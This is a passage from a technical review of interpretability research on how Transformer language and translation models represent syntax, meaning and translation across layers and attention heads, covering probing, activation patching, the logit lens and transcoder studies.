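The systematic review by Graichen and colleagues includes 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information is strongest in Transformer language models. They most often find it strongest in the middle layers, and usually describe it as weaker in other layers, not absent. The reviewers interpret the results as a gradual, overlapping change in the representations rather than a strict pipeline.

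The results in this count are not fully independent, since BERT alone accounts for 30% of all the results in the review's database, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. Graichen and colleagues also note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) describes its best layers in GPT-2 as middle layers, though they were layers 7 and 10 of 12. When the study removed features that responded to ungrammatical sentences, the best result for subject-verb agreement came at layer 10, and the best result for quantifiers, which depend more on meaning, came at layer 7. This reverses the classical order, but the researchers tested only four layers, and few of the removed features affected ungrammatical sentences selectively.

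In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared syntax and meaning directly in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. At each layer, they measured how often two sentences that were close neighbours in one set had partners that were close neighbours in the other. On their scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means that the nearest neighbours match.

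When the researchers concatenated the vectors of the last tokens, sentences with the same syntax had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. In this model, syntactic information is available at every layer, and information about meaning appears later.

To separate the two, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same parts of speech, which gave a syntactic direction s for each sentence. The average over translations into six languages gave a semantic direction. They then removed the part of a sentence's vector x that lies along a direction:

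x′ = x − (x · s / s · s) s

The table gives the best result from any layer on two tests. In the first, a linear probe identifies the sequence of parts of speech. The second checks whether the correct paraphrase is among the three sentences with the most similar vectors.

| Direction removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Semantic | 85% | 66% |
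| Syntactic | 10% | 90% |
| Semantic, from an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntactic, from an unrelated sequence | 81% | 85% |

In these tests, removing one kind of information left the other intact. By the neighbour measure, however, removing the syntactic direction also made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. The two directions together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in those layers, so the vectors also contain much that neither direction captures.

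This design is better than a comparison of unrelated probing tasks, but it treats syntax narrowly, as a sequence of parts of speech. That sequence is largely predictable from the words themselves, so high similarity in the first layers is expected. This similarity does not show when the model works out larger phrases or links between distant words, and no sentence had more than ten words. Paraphrases use different words, which lowers their similarity in the first layers. The measured gap between syntax and meaning may therefore partly reflect the difference between information visible in individual words and information that requires combining them.

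Acevedo and colleagues also found an order during training. In the smaller model Pythia, the syntactic directions accounted for up to about half of the vectors' squared length very early in training, while the share of the semantic directions grew later. A model can therefore acquire syntax before meaning without processing each sentence in that order.

Probe accuracy can also peak at opposite ends of two models of the same size. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish sentences that use idioms, such as "bite the bullet", from ordinary ones. They tested the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In Llama, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in the top layers, between 12 and 16. In Gemma, it peaked at 85% in the input layer and fell almost to chance by the last layer.

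With only 40 sentences, each one changes the accuracy by 2.5 points. The 85% accuracy at the input layer also suggests that many idioms can be recognized from their vocabulary alone, since the embeddings contain no context. The study is more useful as a warning that the layer where a distinction appears can depend on the measure. In Gemma, the probe was most accurate at the bottom, but the distance between the average vectors of the two groups was greatest at layer 25, near the top, where the probe did poorly.

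### A gradual shift, not a sequence of stages

Some of the reported order comes from the method of measurement. Using the same vectors and labels, Li and Subramani found that a linear probe identified a word's inflection about equally well at every layer, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, became less accurate with depth. The exact layer at which a property peaks is therefore a poor basis for ordering levels of language.

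But the measure cannot explain all the differences between layers. Blevins and colleagues used the same words and the same type of probe for all four labels, and the translation encoder's higher layers still gained a larger advantage with every increase in phrase size. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, reproduced the main differences between BERT's layers without a probe, by examining which words each layer predicted for a blank. They also found that the layers for syntactic and semantic information differed between parts of speech, which is hard to reconcile with a single order for the whole sentence.

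The evidence best supports a gradual shift across the layers. Information that depends on a word and its neighbours is accessible early, and information that depends on more of the sentence becomes more accessible in higher layers, until the representations are shaped mainly by what the network must output. The levels of language follow this shift only roughly, because each includes both local and distant relations. In the running example, "capital" is related to "receives" both grammatically, as a modifier, and semantically, as a location, and the experiments give no good reason to expect the network to work out the grammatical relation before the semantic one.

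## Where source words turn into target words

A simple probe can already read many target words from a translation network's encoder. The encoder's vector for "capital", for example, may reflect the German "Hauptstadt" as well as the English word in its context. The work is therefore only partly divided between an encoder that represents the meaning of the source sentence and a decoder that produces the target sentence. Language models have no encoder, so researchers have looked for a division of labour among their attention heads instead.

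### Reading target words from each layer

In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers to translate from English into German. They then froze its weights and tested how well each layer's vectors predict the words of a human translation.

The encoder produces one vector for each source token, but the translation usually has a different number of tokens in a different order. To match the two, Xu and colleagues used the attention weights of the frozen decoder, which link every target position to the source tokens. Six layers with eight heads each give 48 sets of weights, A₁ to A₄₈, and the probe averages them with learned weights pᵢ:

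A = Σᵢ pᵢ Aᵢ

For every target position t, the combined weights give an average of the encoder's vectors:

uₜ = Σⱼ Aⱼₜ hⱼ

The probe multiplies this average by a learned matrix M of 512 by 512 numbers. The translator's own output classifier, W, which also stays frozen, then gives each target word a probability:

p(word | uₜ) = softmax(W M uₜ)

At the position of "Hauptstadt", most of the weight should fall on "capital", so uₜ should be close to the encoder's vector for "capital". The probe is correct if it then gives "Hauptstadt" the highest probability. Only M and the 48 weights need training.

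Probing the decoder requires no alignment. The decoder receives the correct translation up to a certain word, and the probe predicts the next word from a layer's vector at that point. Xu and colleagues also tested each decoder layer without its self-attention, which draws on the translation so far, and without its attention to the source. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder, layer's self-attention removed | Decoder, layer's attention to the source removed |
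|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 40.73 | 13.72 | – | – |
| 1 | 41.85 | 20.52 | 17.46 | 16.47 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 26.06 | 21.03 | 22.91 |
| 3 | 45.49 | 34.13 | 26.68 | 27.79 |
| 4 | 47.14 | 55.00 | 39.43 | 35.32 |
| 5 | 48.35 | 66.14 | 62.60 | 55.84 |
| 6 | 49.22 | 70.80 | 70.13 | 69.03 |

The source embeddings already reach about five sixths of the top encoder layer's accuracy, and each encoder layer adds one or two points. Accuracy rises much more in the decoder, by 57 points, but unevenly, with 32 of those points coming from layers 4 and 5.

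Some of the encoder's success could come from words that are the same in both languages. In the running example, "Obama", "Netanyahu", "in" and "USA" need no translation. This network also used a single table for its source embeddings, target embeddings and classifier, which makes copying easy. But the results for Czech-English were similar, rising from 41.87% to 49.39% in the encoder and from 16.26% to 67.10% in the decoder.

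Xu and colleagues conclude that some lower decoder layers do little decoding, because the source embeddings score higher than the first three decoder layers. But the two scores measure different tasks. Just before "Hauptstadt", the decoder's input is the embedding of "der", so the 13.72% is how often a probe can predict a German word from the one before it. The encoder's probe gets the relevant source word through the attention weights. The lower decoder layers may be selecting which source word to translate next, and a probe that predicts only the target word would miss this.

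The decoder scores also depend on the matrix M. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) repeated the experiment but applied the classifier directly to the decoder layers. The first layer scored 0.0% and the sixth 69.4%. When they removed the sixth layer's attention to the source, accuracy on a set of transcribed talks fell from 68.0% to 5.4%, whereas in the table the same removal lowers accuracy by less than two points. The vector probably still contains the information, but not in the form the classifier needs.

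### Does the decoder's attention give the answer away?

The encoder probe uses attention weights from a decoder that has processed the correct translation up to that point. Some of the probe's accuracy could therefore come from the decoder's information about what comes next.

Xu and colleagues reply that a probe has to learn from pairs of source and target words, and that translated sentences do not show which words correspond. A separate alignment program could supply the pairs, but it would link some source words to several target words and others to none, and the probe would learn these errors. They also point out that the attention weights only determine which encoder vectors the probe combines, and that no decoder vector can flow back into the frozen encoder.

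As a control, Xu and colleagues kept the trained decoder's attention but gave the encoder random weights. The probe then scored 23.66% at both the embeddings and the sixth layer, so training accounts for about 17 points at the embeddings and 26 at the top layer. Attention alone cannot explain these gains, since it was the same in both tests. Xu and colleagues do not explain why the random encoder's two scores are identical, though one would expect six layers of random weights to change the result at least slightly.

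They also ran the test without attention. After training the probe, they applied M and the classifier to each source token in turn, which gives a word-for-word translation in source order. On BLEU-1, which scores individual words and ignores their order, the embeddings scored 33.1, the sixth encoder layer 48.6 and the full network 62.0. On ordinary BLEU, the sixth layer scored only 13.45 and the full network 33.26. The difference is large partly because a word-for-word method cannot reorder words. For example, it cannot move "received" to the end of "Obama has received Netanyahu", as German requires ("Obama hat Netanyahu empfangen").

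In a similar test by Yan and colleagues on the talks, the embeddings did much worse, scoring 15.9 on BLEU-1 compared with 32.5 for the first encoder layer and 40.5 for the sixth. With attention, the embeddings had reached 39.0% accuracy on the same talks and the sixth layer had reached 43.4%. So the evidence that the encoder's layers contain target words is stronger than the evidence that translation starts in the embeddings.

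Errors in the alignment could also make the encoder's scores too low. Earlier research suggested that a Transformer's attention gives poor word alignments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that the alignments are accurate if researchers read the attention one step later, when the target word has become the decoder's input.

The probe's success shows that training arranges the encoder's vectors so that a single linear step often leads to the right target word. The encoder has not necessarily chosen a German word, because M can learn a rough dictionary that turns "capital" into "Hauptstadt". Voita, Sennrich and Titov found that most information about the source word's identity, which such a dictionary needs, survives to the top of a translation encoder.

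Yan and colleagues used the probe to study hallucinations, which are fluent translations almost unrelated to the source. On hallucinated sentences, the probe's accuracy was 28.6% at the embeddings and 31.5% at the sixth encoder layer, about 10 and 12 points lower than on all the talks. Most of the gap was therefore present before any layer had processed the sentence. But they identified hallucinations by very low overlap with the human translation, so their selection may include sentences that the human translated freely, which a word-by-word probe would also get wrong.

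### Deeper encoders and shallower decoders

If the encoder already does part of the translating, a network might need fewer decoder layers. Xu and colleagues tested this by training English-German networks with different numbers of layers and timing them on 3,003 sentences.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BLEU | Parameters (millions) | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to 6 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
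| 6 | 6 | 27.96 | 62.4 | 44 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 28.61 | 60.3 | 31 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 28.47 | 58.2 | 19 | 2.32 |
| 11 | 1 | 27.02 | 57.1 | 13 | 3.38 |
| 18 | 4 | 29.38 | 91.8 | 32 | 1.38 |

The network with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers was more than twice as fast as the standard network and translated slightly better. It also scored slightly higher on English-French and Czech-English. The network with 18 encoder layers and four decoder layers gained 0.8 to 1.4 BLEU on the three language pairs, but it has 47% more parameters, so not all of this gain comes from how the layers are divided.

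The higher speed comes from how the encoder and decoder run, not from where translation happens. The encoder processes all source tokens at once, while the decoder has to run again for every token it writes. Adding ten encoder layers increased the time for the whole test set by only one second.

Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) independently came to a similar design in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*. They compared it with non-autoregressive systems, which produce all target words at once instead of one after another. With a deep enough encoder, a single-layer decoder translated much better than these systems at a comparable speed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, using a single decoder layer lowered the score by almost one BLEU point. Training may explain part of the difference, since Kasai and colleagues also stress the value of knowledge distillation, in which a network learns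 from another network's translations.

These experiments confirm that a network can work well with few decoder layers if it is trained that way from the start, but not that the encoder takes over the work of the missing layers. When Xu and colleagues probed a network with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, accuracy at the top of the encoder was 50.35%, only about one point higher than in the standard network. The first decoder layer raised accuracy from 14.04% to 37.42%, and the second raised it to 68.77%, so the two layers did nearly everything that six do in the standard network. The lower layers of the standard decoder were probably dispensable because it had more layers than it needed.

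### One stack for both jobs

In a decoder-only language model, the same layers process the source and write the translation. Reading and writing are still separate, but by position in the text instead of by layer. Layer 15, for example, helps to build a vector for the English word "capital" when the model reads it, and later helps to choose the German word "Hauptstadt" when the model is about to write it.

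If the prompt names the target language after the source sentence, the source vectors cannot reflect that language, because the mask hides later words. But an encoder trained for one language pair can adapt its vectors to the target language from the first layer.

A language model also has no separate attention from the translation to the source. *Salute the Classic* (2024) looked for word alignments in the attention weights of a fine-tuned language model, averaged over its 32 layers. When the model translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park" into English, nearly all the English tokens gave their largest weight to "in", where the model seemed to collect information. The average therefore does not show which source word a target word comes from.

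In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of attention heads link each target token to the corresponding source token. All the models they studied had such heads, and mostly the same ones were active for different language pairs. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. During pre-training, the number of alignment heads grew quickly, levelled off and then shrank.

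To find such heads, researchers check how often a head's largest attention weight falls on the right source token. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) applies this test to Google's Gemma in a system for simultaneous speech translation, which must determine when enough speech has arrived to write the next word. For each language pair, the system uses the eight best heads, most of which are close together in the later layers. On 78 test texts, only 17% of the attention went to source tokens, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt. In an encoder-decoder, all the decoder's attention to the encoder goes to the source by design.

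### How activation patching works

Alignment heads show where the model looks up a source word. To find the components that make it translate at all, researchers use activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used to study how a model joins the pieces of a word. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, which leads to the right answer, and on a corrupted one, in which only the property under study is missing or wrong. They then copy the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the clean run into the corrupted one and let all later layers recompute their results.

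The component's score is the change in the log probability of the right answer y:

Δ = log p(y | corrupted prompt, component replaced) − log p(y | corrupted prompt)

Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.05 after the corrupted prompt and 0.40 after the replacement. Then Δ is log 8, or about 2.1. If the replacement doesn't change the probability, the component scores zero.

Researchers can also copy a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean one to see how much damage this does. In a variant called path patching, the replaced output affects only selected later components, while the others keep their values from the clean run.

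Patching in either direction finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt largely determines which components appear important.

### Translating single words

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied path patching to Llama 2, which has 32 layers. Their prompts gave an English word such as "cloud", followed by the Chinese word for "Chinese", and the model had to supply the translation. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced the language name with a word like "Nothing". They used only words that are a single token in both languages, so one prediction contained the complete answer.

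Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score of the right word by more than 1%. These heads were mainly in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Two translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of them, and opposite directions, such as Chinese-English and English-Chinese, shared more than 70%. Disabling the most important heads one after another reduced accuracy steeply, while disabling random heads changed it by at most about 2%.

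Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads by whether they attend to the source word, to tokens that indicate the task, such as a language name or a colon, or to neighbouring tokens. The feed-forward networks had little effect up to layer 14. From layer 15 on, their additions to the vector became more similar to the target word. When neither language was English, these additions passed through a form closer to English along the way.

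They also fine-tuned only the important heads, about 4% of the model's parameters. This improved Chinese-English translation from 15.6 to 21.3 BLEU, compared with 20.4 when they trained all the parameters and 16.9 when they trained randomly chosen components. The published version of the study, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, takes these results as a sign that the same components matter for whole sentences. But for English-Chinese, training the important heads raised the score from 17.0 to 30.7, and training random components raised it to 26.4, more than two thirds of that improvement. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore does not depend on these particular heads.

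The corrupted prompts keep "cloud" and change only the task, so patching mainly detects heads that respond to the task or the target language. A head that retrieves the meaning of "cloud" in both versions would not stand out.

### Separate heads for language and meaning

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of corrupted prompt to separate two kinds of head. Their clean prompt consists of five example sentences with translations, followed by a new sentence, with no instruction. In one corrupted version, the example translations are correct but in various wrong languages, and in the other, they are in the right language but unrelated to their source sentences. They call the heads they find with the wrong languages "language heads" and those they find with the unrelated sentences "translation heads".

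A translated sentence has many tokens, and not all of them are useful for this test. The German translation of the running example starts with "Obama", which would be the same in French, so the first word reveals nothing about the choice of language. Lasnier and colleagues therefore fed the model the correct translation and measured at each token how much the two prompts' predictions differed. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

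KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(word) log [P(word) / Q(word)]

They then patched at the token with the largest difference. Using the first token instead usually led to similar heads, though the choice of token mattered more in small models.

The experiments covered models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and 20 translation directions, between English and ten other languages. For each type of corruption, only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same for all directions. The researchers then compared the top 5% of heads for each type. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.13, so about 23% of the heads in one group were also in the other. Two random groups of this size would share about 5%, so the two functions use mostly different heads but overlap more than expected by chance.

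### Switching translation on and off

Lasnier and colleagues then tested whether these heads are enough to make a model translate. They averaged each head's output over many clean prompts and added the averages to the model's vectors while it processed a sentence without examples or instructions. Gemma 3 translated about as well as with an explicit instruction when they used about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads, but not when they used only one of the two groups.

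The averages from translation heads also worked when they came from a different pair of languages, except for Wolof, which the model writes poorly. The averages from language heads were specific to the target language. When the researchers converted these averages into the most similar words, they got "Quebec" and "France" for French, and "Kenya" and "Tanzania" for Swahili.

These averages come from many other sentences, so they cannot contain the meaning of the sentence being translated. The translation heads appear to carry the general task of writing something equivalent to the source, while the content has to come from the source tokens by another route. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports internal features that start translation and transfer to larger models of the same family.

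Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the model needs the heads by setting the output of 1% or more of them to zero and giving the model a normal instruction.

| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model mixes several languages | The output stays in English, and quality falls gradually |
| Translation heads | Quality falls gradually, with repeated source text and poor translations | The output stays in English, but quality falls drastically |

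Removing random heads did much less damage. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference between translation directions to the large share of English in the training data. A model writes English by default, so the language heads matter mainly when it writes another language.

### Comparing the lists of heads

The studies found that a few heads matter far more than the rest, but they differ on which ones. Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 and compared the English-Chinese results with those of Zhang and colleagues. Four of the five most important heads in the word-translation study were language heads, as expected from prompts that remove the name of the language. The most important head in that study, which is in the last layer, had almost no effect in the sentence experiments.

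In a Qwen model, Lasnier and colleagues also did not find the token alignment heads of Liu and colleagues among the heads they identified, which they attribute to the different aims of the two methods. The averaging probably also contributes, because an alignment head retrieves a different word in every sentence, so its average output contains little that could help with any particular sentence.

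The heads that the comparison identifies also overlap in depth. In Llama 2, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31, the translation heads are in layers 9, 12 and 15, and the language heads are in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30. The model thus seems to determine what kind of text to write and in which language in roughly the same part of the network.

Heads that matter for a particular language can also be in much lower layers. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) searched three models for heads that affect how well the model predicts ordinary text in a given language, and found them mostly in the lower layers. Disabling the heads for Chinese in one model, Aya, raised its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1. Disabling random heads raised it only to 8.94. This test covers everything a model does with a language, including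 recognising its words, whereas the language heads of Lasnier and colleagues only have to signal which language comes next.

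## Whether the middle layers hold meaning independent of language

The attention heads that switch a language model to translation carry the task and the target language, so the content of the sentence has to reach the output in some other form. If that form is an interlingua, "capital" and "Hauptstadt" lead to nearly the same vector in the middle of the network, and the model needs no separate mechanism for each pair of languages. At the other extreme, the model maps source words to target words separately for each pair. A network can also have representations that overlap across languages but stay partly specific to each. Much of the evidence for an interlingua also fits this third possibility.

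### Translating between languages never paired in training

The first evidence came from networks built only for translation. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained single LSTM networks on several language pairs at once. They kept the usual design and only added a token at the start of each source sentence to name the target language. With this token, a user can request a language pair that was missing from the training data, which is called zero-shot translation.

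One network learned to translate from Portuguese into English and from English into Spanish. A second network of the same size learned those two directions and their reverses. Neither network's training data included Portuguese sentences paired with Spanish translations.

| System | BLEU, Portuguese to Spanish |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, trained on two directions | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on four directions | 24.75 |
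| Two networks, with English text in between | 30.91 |
| Network trained on Portuguese-Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Four-direction network after a little training on such pairs | 31.77 |

The second network did better although its extra training was in reading Spanish and writing Portuguese, the opposite of what the test required. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned a form of interlingua. But translating through English scored six points higher, and the two methods should have scored about the same if the network had converted every source sentence into language-independent meaning. The gap was larger for Spanish and Japanese, which are unrelated, with a network for 12 language pairs scoring 9.14 on zero-shot translation and 18.00 through English.

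The researchers also examined the context vectors, the weighted averages of encoder vectors that the decoder receives. They used a network trained on English-Japanese and English-Korean in both directions, and had it translate 74 sentences, each available in all three languages, from every language into the other two. This gave 9,978 context vectors, which they plotted with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a map. The vectors clustered by meaning. One cluster contained the vectors from translating a single sentence about the height of the stratosphere from all three source languages.

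The clusters are tight partly because each source sentence was translated twice, which gives two sets of vectors for the same words. Numbers that look the same in all three languages, such as "10km" and "50km" in the stratosphere sentence, also make the clusters tighter. But neither factor explains why whole sentences in English, Japanese and Korean ended up together.

In the map for the first Portuguese-Spanish network, however, many of the zero-shot translations formed a large region of their own, away from the two trained directions. The further a zero-shot translation's vectors were from those of a trained pair, the lower its BLEU score tended to be (correlation −0.42). This network seems to have had a shared representation for only some sentences.

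### One encoder for 103 languages

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) measured how much the representations of different languages overlap at each layer of a Transformer. They trained the model on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate 102 languages to and from English. They then compared its representations of nearly 3,000 sentences that had translations in every language, so that differences in content could not affect the comparison.

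The SVCCA method first averages the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, giving one vector per sentence at each layer. For each language, it then keeps only the directions that account for 99% of the variation between sentences. The score for two languages is the average correlation from canonical correlation analysis, which Voita, Sennrich and Titov used to compare layers.

The languages grouped by family, by branches within a family, and by smaller branches within those. In the embeddings, they also grouped by alphabet, but this grouping became weaker in higher layers. Serbian and Croatian are very similar languages, but in the training data Serbian was in Cyrillic letters and Croatian in Roman letters. They were still each other's nearest neighbours from the start, and they overlapped by the top of the encoder.

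For translation into English, the encoder's representations of different source languages became more similar at each layer, as an interlingua would require. Even at the top layer, however, they were "far from perfectly aligned", and Kudugunta and colleagues suggest that different languages occupy only partly overlapping regions. For translation from English, representations of the same English sentences became less similar at higher layers, depending on the target language. An encoder that represented only meaning would produce the same representation for every target language.

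SVCCA is also a lenient test of similarity because it ignores linear transformations. Two languages can score high if one set of vectors is a rotated or stretched version of the other, even if no single decoder could process both in the same way. A high score is therefore compatible with separate but parallel representations, while the remaining differences are harder to reconcile with a full interlingua. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* adds that these early studies did not quantify the overlap for each language and paid little attention to whether it helps one language benefit from another's training data.

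According to a literature review by Brinton and colleagues, researchers in later work on translation networks usually had to impose an interlingua, for example by forcing all languages through a narrow shared layer. Networks that shared everything translated worse than networks that kept some components for individual languages. The translation networks learned mainly from pairs of translated sentences, whereas language models learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages.

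### Reading a middle layer with the output vocabulary

A language model's last step multiplies the top layer's vector by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and applies softmax. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector h from a lower layer l:

p(token | hₗ) = softmax(U hₗ)

The lens shows which token the model would produce if the remaining layers were skipped. It needs no training because the vectors have the same size at every layer. But it can miss information that a layer contains in another form, a problem that also affected Yan and colleagues' test of a translation decoder.

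In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) with the translation missing. The researchers chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so that they could read the probabilities of both words directly from each layer.

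In the lower half of the model, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word later overtook it and dominated roughly the last five layers. The table shows the three phases in the largest version, which has 80 layers. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token and has a maximum of about 15 bits. The last column shows how closely the vector aligns with the vectors of output tokens, where 100% is how closely those token vectors typically align with each other.

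| Layers | Entropy | Leading language | Alignment with output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

The pattern also appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence, and in most languages even when it only had to repeat a word. But when it repeated Chinese words, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer caused this difference. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If a word is always split into several tokens, the middle layers have no single token for it, so an English word can more easily come first.

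### English words or shared concepts

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent a concept, which the final layers then turn into a word of the target language. They think the concept lies near the words for it in every language, but nearest to the English word because most of the training text was English. They prefer this reading of the results to one in which the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into Chinese.

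They base this on the low alignment in the middle layers. Most of each vector there points in directions that have little effect on the next token, so the vector contains much more than an English word. That counts against the simplest version of the first reading. But the vector could still contain what is essentially an English word, with the rest holding the context and the target language. The measurement does not show what the rest holds.

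The two readings imply different translation errors. French "tu" and "vous" both become "you" in English, while German distinguishes "du" from "Sie". A model that translated French into German through English words would often confuse the German forms, but one that used concepts need not. The experiments could not show this difference because the researchers chose words with a ready English equivalent.

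*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the lens itself unreliable, with implausible results for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed training a small conversion for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use this version because the conversion would learn to turn an English-looking vector into the Chinese answer, which would hide the effect they were looking for.

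### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test how Llama 2 uses its vectors during translation. They gave the 32-layer version of the model 200 pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and recorded which word the model then produced.

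| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, copying the vector makes no difference, so the last token contains nothing specific to the translation yet. From layer 12 it contains the output language, and a few layers later it also contains the concept. The language can change while the concept stays the same. The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

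These results fit two explanations. Concept and language could be independent, so that the model only needs one way of writing each language. Or the model could represent "book" differently in each language, and translate with a separate mechanism for each pair. To decide between them, the researchers copied vectors from the word being translated, where the concept should be stored, at a given layer and all the layers above it. If concept and language are independent, the vector for a word in language i is a sum:

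vᵢ = c + lᵢ

where c is the concept and lᵢ the language. The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σᵢ vᵢ = c + (1/k) Σᵢ lᵢ

so the concept survives intact and only the language becomes a mixture. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should be a blend that no pair-specific mechanism could use.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than when they inserted a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same language did not have this effect. Six other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23, which was trained to be multilingual, also did better with the average. The models could also write a definition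 from such an average about as well as from the word itself.

This is strong evidence against a separate mechanism for each pair, at least for common nouns, because it draws on what the model does with the vectors as well as on their similarity. It does not settle whether the shared form is a concept or an English word. If all five languages led to a vector close to that of the English word "book", their average would also be close to it, and the model would translate it equally well.

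The vectors could also be partly language-specific. Averaging them works as long as they share enough content for the later layers to use, even though each may also contain detail that the average loses. Some of the improvement may come from removing ambiguity, as Körner and colleagues found when they averaged vectors for words such as "avocat". Dumas and colleagues did not test words without a close equivalent in other languages, such as their example of the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

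### What a transcoder does

Patching whole vectors cannot show which parts of them the languages share, so researchers use transcoders, which break a layer's computation into simpler parts. A single unit in a feed-forward network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the feed-forward networks using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

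In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features come from the vector h that enters the feed-forward network:

fₗ = max(0, Eₗ hₗ + bₗ)

The features of a layer help to reconstruct the output of the feed-forward network in that layer and in every layer above it:

mₖ = Σₗ Dₗₖ fₗ + dₖ

where the sum runs over the layers up to k. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and d so that m comes close to the real output, with a penalty for active features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to find out what it represents, and calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers others. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the predicted token.

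Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a transcoder with 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language. These features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Shared circuitry increased with model size.

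The interlingua account predicts this order of events, and a commercial model is a more relevant case than a small research model. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. The graphs describe the transcoder, which reproduces the model imperfectly and takes its attention patterns as given, so they are only hypotheses about the model. The researchers test these hypotheses by suppressing or replacing features and observing the output.

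### A model that never read English

A feature that is active in several languages could still be an English feature if English dominates the training data. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20% across these models, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. One more model was trained without English.

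For each feature, they counted the text samples in each language that activated it. With p as each language's share of these samples, the feature's multilingual score is

H = −Σ p log p / log 5

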